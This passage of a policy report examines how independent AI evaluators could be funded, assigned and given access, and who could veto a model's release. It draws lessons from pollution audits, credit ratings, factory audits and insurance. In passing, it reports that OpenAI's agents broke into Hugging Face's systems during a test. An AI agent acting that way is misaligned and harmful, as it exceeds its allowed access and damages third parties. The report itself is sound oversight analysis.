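| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The package cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but suspiciously many readings still fell just under the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

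Plants also responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the control plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

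The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. They also had the most to fear from the board, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the package as a whole, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The accuracy bonus is the one partial exception, because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, which suggests that it had its own effect. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

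The parts probably depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with backchecks. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip the sampling.

In January 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees for auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), it had still not introduced on-site backchecks four years later, and officials were scrutinising the reports themselves. 3ie suggests that this may be due to a lack of staff or money, or to the influence of existing auditors. Gujarat was therefore using a combination that the experiment had never tested, without the backchecks that let a regulator find out whether auditors are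 telling the truth.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these opinions. In 1970, Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the four-year gap to compare Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the rise.

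S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid higher fees.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* points out that an agency under contract to an issuer should learn more private information about it, which could be a more innocent explanation for the higher ratings. But better information would presumably lower some ratings too, and it does not easily explain why the increases were limited to bonds with a stronger conflict of interest.

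The rating failures before the 2008 financial crisis were much larger than this modest distortion of a fifth of a category. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that agencies had later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, along with faulty computer models, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight. A Senate subcommittee also found that year that competition for business had affected ratings. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* reports critics' view that payment by issuers made ratings too favourable.

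Issuers had already been paying the rating agencies for more than thirty years by then, so that can't be the whole explanation. Mortgage securities were also complicated and had a short track record. A few large banks brought the agencies a lot of this work, so offending one of them lost an agency more business than offending a company that sold bonds every few years.

The think tank PPI defends the arrangement, arguing that ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that lower-rated mortgage securities did default more often during the crisis. That shows the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly, but they could still have rated nearly all of them too highly. Investors seem to allow for some of the bias. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) found that investors demand higher interest when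 an issuer-paid rating is more favorable than one that investors paid for.

After the crisis, Congress came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. In 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign agencies to rate mortgage securities and similar products. The weaker final law told the SEC to study the idea and then adopt an assignment system unless it found a better alternative, as Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains. The SEC's December 2012 report set out three options and recommended holding a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick.

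The roundtable took place in May 2013. More than six years later, the SEC had still not decided whether payment by issuers needed reform (Ivey 2019, *SEC Still Weighing Changes to Rating Service Pay*). GlobalCapital's *SEC fine no panacea for ratings risk* says the proposals "went nowhere". Congress had told the SEC what to do but had let it opt out, and had set no deadline for that decision.

The reform might also have achieved less than its supporters hoped. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that there is ample evidence that issuers shop for high ratings, but denies that ending the practice would be enough to make ratings more accurate. An agency with guaranteed work has less reason to flatter issuers, but it may also have little reason to analyze them carefully. The backchecks and bonuses in Gujarat addressed this lack of incentive for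 careful work.

### Factory audits

Clothing brands and other large buyers send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, locked fire exits and other violations. Sometimes the buyer pays for the audit and sometimes the supplier does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing company carried out at nearly 6,000 suppliers.

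When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer violations (5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. That may be because returning auditors look for the problems they already know about, or have grown friendly with the managers.

Short and colleagues did not run an experiment, but they made the comparison fairer by looking at audits of the same factory over time and allowing for the year and the size of the audit team. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence the decision. The study shows that auditors reported fewer violations, but not how many they missed, because nobody made backchecks.

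The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, partly because the two studies measured different things. All the factory audits came from one auditing company, so the results largely exclude the effect of shopping between auditing companies. The Gujarat package also changed much more than who paid the auditors.

The number of violations auditors reported varied with the team's gender mix and training, as well as with who paid. Mixed-gender teams reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations, so roughly four courses would offset the effect of supplier payment. An independent inspector with little training could therefore miss more violations than a well-trained one paid by the supplier.

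### What can keep a paid inspector honest

Some auditors in Gujarat were accurate even though their clients chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues could measure the accuracy of 17 auditors who worked for control plants. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, but the underreporting was statistically significant for only seven of them. The remaining two auditors showed no significant bias.

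Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy also seemed to earn fees about 12% higher than those at the 25th, although with so few auditors this could be chance. Clients of the more accurate auditors faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. The most likely explanation is that cleaner plants paid for a trustworthy auditor to show the board that they had little to hide.

Reputation can therefore support a market for honest inspection, but the companies that most need an honest inspector are the least likely to hire one. A careful AI developer might pay extra for a demanding evaluator, while a careless developer might choose a more lenient one.

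Reputation also deters dishonesty more when an inspector has many clients. Suppose an evaluator earns equal fees from five developers. Failing a model may cost it one client, or a fifth of its income, but a dishonest pass will cost it all five if anyone finds out. A dishonest pass therefore makes financial sense if the chance of exposure is below 20%. For an evaluator with 100 clients, that threshold falls to 1%.

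Legal liability can make getting caught more expensive. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and several states over its mortgage ratings. But investors had lost their money years earlier, and the threat of liability had not prevented the inflated ratings. That threat would be weaker for a small AI evaluator that could never pay damages on that scale.

The evidence for repeated inspection is somewhat better. When colleges began making backchecks at the control plants in Gujarat, auditors who had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at other control plants, which still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that checking can improve an inspector's work even when the client pays the inspector. They also cite research on hospitals in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption in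 purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measured AI evaluators, but the same incentives apply to them. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries. They expect auditors chosen by the company they audit to be lenient in order to be chosen again. But they also find that such auditors can usually get staff and money more flexibly than a public body can. There are only about half a dozen leading AI developers, so an evaluator that loses one as a client may struggle to replace it.

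Developers can also offer evaluators access, which matters as well as money. Polluting plants in Gujarat were legally required to submit to an audit, and the board could close those that did not, though roughly three in ten still filed no report in a given year. American AI developers, by contrast, decide whether to admit an evaluator and how much it sees. Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs access to do research, attract staff and stay relevant. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not remove that dependence if a developer could still give a friendly evaluator months inside the company and a critical one two weeks with the public version of the model.

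The shortage of evaluators limits shopping, since a developer with two evaluators to choose from has fewer chances of a mistaken pass than one with five. But it also makes random assignment less useful. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year. If only three teams can test a model for help with biological weapons, each will keep meeting the same developers, and a backcheck may have to come from the evaluator's direct competitor. Frequent rotation would also mean that new teams repeatedly have to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know a client.

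Backchecks are also harder to interpret in AI. Two laboratories that test the same waste water by the same method should get similar results, but two honest teams testing the same model can get quite different ones, as happened with Alder, because one has better tools or spends longer looking. An evaluator whose bonus depended on matching the second team might stop looking once it had found what most teams would find. A backcheck in AI should therefore test whether the first evaluator followed the protocol and reported everything it saw, as well as whether the scores agree.

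Dishonesty would also be harder to spot from the scores alone. Duflo and colleagues could see false readings clustered just below the limit because they had data on several pollutants from hundreds of plants. Developers release too few frontier models for such a pattern to show clearly.

The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the state pollution board was likely to punish them once it had accurate readings. An American AI developer can usually release a model even after an accurate report finds serious problems with it.

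## Ways to fund and assign AI evaluators

AI evaluators rely on donations, fees, public money and free computing from the companies they test. The White House accord of September 2026 does little to clarify these arrangements. It calls for independent assessments but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, does not say who is qualified to conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire a firm to review safeguards that the firm had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

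### How evaluators live now

METR relies mainly on donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take gifts from frontier developers' employees. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the EU AI Office. The rule on employees used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from developers' staff if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

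Some of the remaining money is indirectly linked to the industry. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic.

METR does not seem short of money. Its *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR still uses large amounts of free computing from developers. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test, and METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR could have bought the credits with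 less than 1% of its new commitments, but the money would have gone to OpenAI.

Apollo Research generally charges the companies it evaluates a fair market fee that never depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses other grants or investments from those companies, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules address bribes and side business, but not the hope of being hired again, which an evaluator that depends on fees for its income cannot easily give up.

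A third organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees who, its founder says, "know where the bodies are buried". METR turns such donors away. Employees who give because they distrust their employer are unlikely to want a lenient audit, but many also own shares in the company.

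An evaluator's independence also depends on who can change its report. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports to the company for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did not need the companies' approval, though they saw a draft a week before publication. They could still remove confidential information about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also have left the project partway through without any announcement.

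METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and some of its judgement calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. No company was paying METR, so a ban on developers' money would not have removed this pressure.

Government institutes have different limits. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year, roughly six times the $15 million budget of the US testing centre, CAISI. CAISI gets some help from private companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of tests, built by the data company Scale, that should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The tests may be excellent, but Meta, an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

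### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

The dispute broke out in January 2025. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have been more open, but said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems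 from OpenAI.

When Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 that April, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The result does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model was a different version, OpenAI had probably let the earlier one use more computing power, and the two tests did not use exactly the same problems. But outsiders had no good way to rule out cheating, and the main purpose of an independent benchmark is to let them do so.

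Apollo's rules would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI's payment did not depend on a score. The trouble was that the money bought access to the questions and months of silence about OpenAI's role. A funder of tests should have to disclose its role from the start and should never see the problems that decide the score. Epoch now gets much of its money elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder.

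### Are the evaluators too close to the people they judge?

Some people distrust evaluators for reasons other than who pays them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long supported work on AI risk. Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

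METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at developers are well suited to evaluating models.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a flat no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

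The two complaints concern opposite biases and call for different remedies. An evaluator who shares effective altruists' worries about AI might exaggerate a danger, so a second team with a different outlook should check the work. Someone with friends or a spouse at the developer might play the danger down and should stay out of that evaluation. METR's reply about money is relevant but does not answer either complaint.

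Replacing these groups with ordinary audit firms would solve one problem but create another, because neither auditors nor technical evaluators are qualified to judge everything. Desai, who runs an audit firm, says that auditors know how to examine a company's controls and records, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them.

### Five designs

| Design | Who pays | Who assigns the evaluator | Who can withdraw the money | Who guarantees access |
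|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody, beyond the terms of the contract |
| Levy with neutral assignment | All covered developers | An independent body | The legislature | The law that creates the levy, if it includes a right of access |
| Public money | Taxpayers | A public agency | The legislature or ministers | Nobody, unless the agency has legal powers |
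| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | The donors | Nobody |
| Insurers | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer | The developer, by changing insurers | The insurer, by refusing cover without it |

Developers can already hire evaluators without any new law, but they keep every kind of control listed in the table unless they sign it away. Philanthropic funding removes the developer's fee, but it lets donors choose which dangers get attention, and they may lose interest. Public money best suits tests that involve secret information about weapons. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argued that governments would need to find a way to fund the bodies that oversee and validate tests, because the work is detailed and expensive. More than two years later, the US budget for this work is still small.

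A levy is the only one of the five options in which the developer neither chooses nor directly pays its evaluator and the funding doesn't depend on donors or a yearly budget vote. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something close to a levy. Companies would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for the top companies at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum could bring the founding members together and provide the first money, so the plan would begin with the industry's consent.

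### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and their auditors. Developers that joined would pay the clearinghouse a fee, and it would assign each of them an auditor that had met minimum standards. The government would oversee the audit firms directly. The plan is also meant to give new audit firms steady funding, which would ease the shortage of evaluators.

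Like the Gujarat experiment, the proposal would stop members from shopping for a lenient auditor and make auditors less afraid of losing a client.

But the fee is voluntary, whereas the law required Gujarat's factories to have an audit. Developers that expect a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse and keep hiring their own evaluators, so its members would mostly be the companies that least need neutral assignment.

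The right to leave also gives members influence over the clearinghouse. Suppose five developers each pay $6 million a year, and one objects to an auditor or a critical report. If it leaves, the clearinghouse loses a fifth of its income and, more importantly, all access to that developer's models. The clearinghouse's managers would know this when they chose the next auditor. The accounting board FASB had a similar weakness until Congress replaced voluntary contributions with a compulsory fee.

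Valuable benefits could make membership hard to refuse. For example, federal agencies might buy AI only from members, or courts might treat a clearinghouse audit as evidence that a developer had taken reasonable care. Requiring members to stay for several years would weaken threats to leave. These measures would help, but if Congress has to pass a law anyway, a compulsory fee would be simpler.

Making the clearinghouse a federal body could also expose it to political pressure. The federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have exposed agencies to more partisan influence. An administration could use the clearinghouse to send friendly auditors to companies it liked and hostile ones to companies it disliked. Choosing by lottery among all qualified auditors without a conflict of interest, and publishing the result, would make this harder.

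### What a levy might cost

The $400,000 of computing in the Hugging Face investigation gives a rough starting point for a budget. The other figures here are assumptions:

- Five developers each release five models a year that need an outside evaluation, which makes 25 evaluations.
- A second team repeats 20% of them as backchecks, bringing the total to 30.
- Each evaluation uses $400,000 of computing.
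- Six people work on each one for two months. If each costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, staff also cost $400,000 per evaluation.
- Administration and security add 25%.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 30 × $400,000 | $12 million |
| Staff | 30 × $400,000 | $12 million |
| Administration and security | 25% of $24 million | $6 million |
| Total | | $30 million |

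Divided equally, the $30 million levy would be $6 million per developer, less than the lowest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest for a top company. The total is twice the current budget of the American testing centre. If each model needed three separate evaluations, for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the total would rise to $90 million, or $18 million per developer.

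The computing figure could easily be several times too high or too low, because it comes from one incident investigation rather than a routine test. The staff costs are guesses. A serious trial of safeguards against biological weapons might also need hundreds of attempts by human experts, which could cost more than the rest of the evaluation. Still, cost would be a good reason for a leading developer to object only if the budget were many times too low.

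Much of the computing money would go back to the developers, since only they can sell time on their own unreleased models. A law could instead require them to supply the computing free, which would cut the levy in this example to $15 million. The EU's Code of Practice already expects developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Free computing is a problem mainly when the developer can decide how much to give and to whom, so the rule should set the amount.

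### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and also by the Institute for Law & AI, criticizes plans to license private verifiers because developers would typically choose and pay them, giving them a reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. A verifier that wrongly passes a model may lose its reputation, but an insurer would have to pay for the damage.

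Inspection and insurance have been combined before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than twenty entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this association as the beginning of the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect cars and many other products in Germany.

An insurer with many clients may also pay for safety work that no single client would. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing a house. A homeowner who does this also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer that covered most frontier developers might likewise pay for research into better safeguards and share the results among them.

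The incentive works best for losses the insurer can afford. Suppose a developer's model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and an inspection costing $5 million would halve that chance. The inspection reduces the expected loss by

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million a year,

so an insurer that covers the full loss should pay for it.

Now suppose the danger is a disaster that would cost $100 billion and has a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year. Halving the chance reduces the expected loss to society by $50 million a year. But if the policy pays out no more than $2 billion, the insurer's own expected loss falls by only

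0.0005 × $2 billion = $1 million a year.

The insurer would not spend $5 million on the inspection, although society would gain ten times the cost. In general, an insurer cares about a loss only up to the policy limit or the amount of capital it has, whichever is smaller. It may still prevent some disasters by accident, if the faults that cause them also cause smaller and more frequent losses.

A careless insurer can also go unnoticed for a long time when losses are rare. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores the risk has a 90% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without paying for one. During that time, it can charge less than a more careful competitor. A developer could then shop for a lenient insurer, as it might shop for a lenient evaluator.

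Insurers do not seem eager for the job. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked the government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their clients use or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and even then insurers could price the risk but not check it well enough to reduce it. Both sources are mostly about businesses that use AI. Frontier developers would be easier to inspect closely because there are so few of them, but that also makes it harder for an insurer to spread its losses.

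Several proposals try to extend cover to larger disasters:

- Developers could insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that if the law made each firm partly liable for catastrophic failures by its peers, they might form a mutual insurer, as large US law firms have, and watch one another more closely. They would know what to look for, though the same firms might prefer to settle problems quietly.
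- Investors could take the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors regular interest but take their money if a defined disaster occurs. The money sits in a separate account from the start, so it will be there when needed. But bondholders would have no more access to a model than anyone else, and would need an evaluator they could trust.
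- The government could be the insurer. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme that would charge developers fees according to the risk they create. A government can pay far more than a company, but Trout concedes that it could not cover an existential catastrophe either.

So insurance could pay for good scrutiny of moderate, fairly frequent harms, but much less scrutiny of the disasters that people fear most from frontier models. Those disasters still require an inspector who will investigate the risk even without expecting an insurance claim.

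### Money without access

METR's $71 million does not give it a right of access to developers, and more money would not change that. Platformer reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days on the Hugging Face investigation, and that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. They had a lot to cover, since the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They still produced a 91-page report that alarmed many readers.

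Access has improved since METR's early years, when it said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments from developers (quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*). In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the access still falls short of what Altman promised. Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can end it at any time.

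Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit money and access together for several years. A contract or law that did this would have to settle several things:

- Access should last as long as the funding. An evaluator with five years of money and one year of access still has to please the developer every year.
- The text should list what evaluators can see, such as models without trained refusals, the models' written reasoning, internal test results and relevant staff.
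- Someone other than the developer should decide disputed redactions, and every report should say how much the developer removed.
- If a developer cuts off access early, it should have to give notice and public reasons, and still pay its share. Without a further penalty, a rich company might gladly pay to keep evaluators out.
- The right of access should belong to whichever evaluator the neutral body assigns, so that the developer cannot reserve it for a favourite.

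In return for deep access, developers would need evaluators to have strong security, because that access makes evaluators targets for thieves and spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A small nonprofit that holds the secrets of four competing developers needs security closer to the developers' own than to a university department's, and the levy would have to pay for it.

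## Holding the veto over release

An evaluator with money and access can find out that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to stop its release. The strength of a veto depends on who has to prove their case, what happens if its holder does nothing, and who hears an appeal.

### Five forms of veto

| Form | Who has to prove their case | If the holder does nothing | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
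| Approval before release | The developer, who must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays off the market | Usually a court, after any appeal inside the agency |
| Release unless blocked within a fixed period | The agency, which must find grounds to object in time | The developer can release the model | Usually a court |
| Court order | The government, which must persuade a judge | The developer can release the model | A higher court |
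| Refusal of a certificate | The developer, who must satisfy the certifier | The model has no certificate, which matters only if the law or customers demand one | The certifier's appeals panel, then its accreditor or a court |
| The company's own board | In practice, the staff who want a delay | Management releases the model on schedule | Nobody outside the company, apart from a rare shareholder lawsuit |

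Alder, for example, solved 17 problems in its developer's test and 23 in the outside evaluator's, and a score of 20 would block its release. If release requires approval, the developer has to justify discounting the 23. If the government needs a court order to stop the release, its lawyers have to defend the 23 against the developer's experts and then convince a judge that solving laboratory-planning problems could lead to real deaths. The same evidence could easily block the release under the first rule and allow it under the second.

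American medicines law has included both of the first two forms. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or extended the period. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still doing so in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval, so a drug could no longer reach the market because a reviewer missed a deadline, as thalidomide could have.

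Meanwhile, the company had given thalidomide experimentally to about 20,000 Americans through more than a thousand doctors. A veto over public release would leave a similar gap in AI if developers could still use an unapproved model internally or give it to selected customers.

The default matters most when the agency is short of staff. Suppose developers finish 25 models a year, one in five of them unsafe, and the agency can review only 20. If release requires approval, five models are waiting at the end of the first year, about four of them safe, and the queue grows by five every year. If developers can release any model the agency has not blocked in time, five models a year go out unreviewed, and on average one of them is unsafe.

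*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that a plan to tie release to testing by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would have real force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It also argues that, because there are roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

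A certificate can work as a veto even if no law requires it. Many American shops will not stock an electrical appliance unless a recognised laboratory has certified it. Buyers of AI do not yet routinely require certificates, so a developer that was denied one today could release its model anyway.

A company's board can act faster than any agency and can see everything the company knows. In 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release over safety concerns. But directors may be unable to use their powers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in charge five days later. Directors who blocked an important model might face similar pressure from staff and investors, although the dispute over Altman was not about a particular release.

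The right form of veto also depends on whether anyone can undo a release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, so a power to recall the model may be enough for moderate risks. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can copy them and no official can get them back, so a veto works only if the developer needs approval before release.

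Recall has political support. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the practical question of whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure before an emergency.

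### The American proposals

Federal officials veto AI model releases, although no federal statute is designed to give them that power. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

In the best-known case, the June suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, the government relied on export control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies. A developer can still bring a constitutional claim, but it cannot ask a judge to decide whether the agency acted reasonably. The government does not have to publish the standard it applied, and the order stays in force until the government withdraws it.

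Three bills before Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would replace this with a more regular process. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before release, with private verification organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A statute would still be an improvement if it set out the conditions for approval. Unless the statute provided otherwise, a developer could also challenge a refusal in federal court, or ask the court to order a decision if the agency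 delayed unreasonably. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before public release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An evaluator who works at a developer every day should learn much more than a visitor, but may also grow friendly with its staff.

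The draft's timing is a weakness. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model without the evaluators and standards that are supposed to inform the decision. A developer that releases five models a year would release seven or eight in that time. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and limits the emergency power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

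ARI's blueprint describes an emergency procedure in more detail:

1. A senior official in an office named by statute orders a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model, or to recall it. The order takes effect at once.
2. It lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
3. If the government does ask, the order stays in force while the court considers the case quickly. It lapses if the court has not ruled within a fixed period, whose length ARI leaves open.
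4. To uphold the order, the court must find substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. The developer can then appeal in the normal way.

Delay by the government or the court therefore ends the order, which protects developers from a temporary ban becoming permanent. The "substantial evidence" standard may favour the government, however, because in American administrative law it usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. That can be less than it takes to show that the conclusion is more likely than not. In medicines law, by contrast, the company must supply the substantial evidence, to show that its drug works.

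ARI expects officials to use the emergency power rarely. Each developer's safety framework would have to state the conditions for stopping work on a model. In an ordinary dispute with the government over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop work until the two sides settled it.

Anthropic's confidential draft bill relies more heavily on judges. The Commerce Department would have to ask a court to block a release that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or very costly damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* notes that this would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. That is plausible, because officials can currently use export controls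 without asking a judge.

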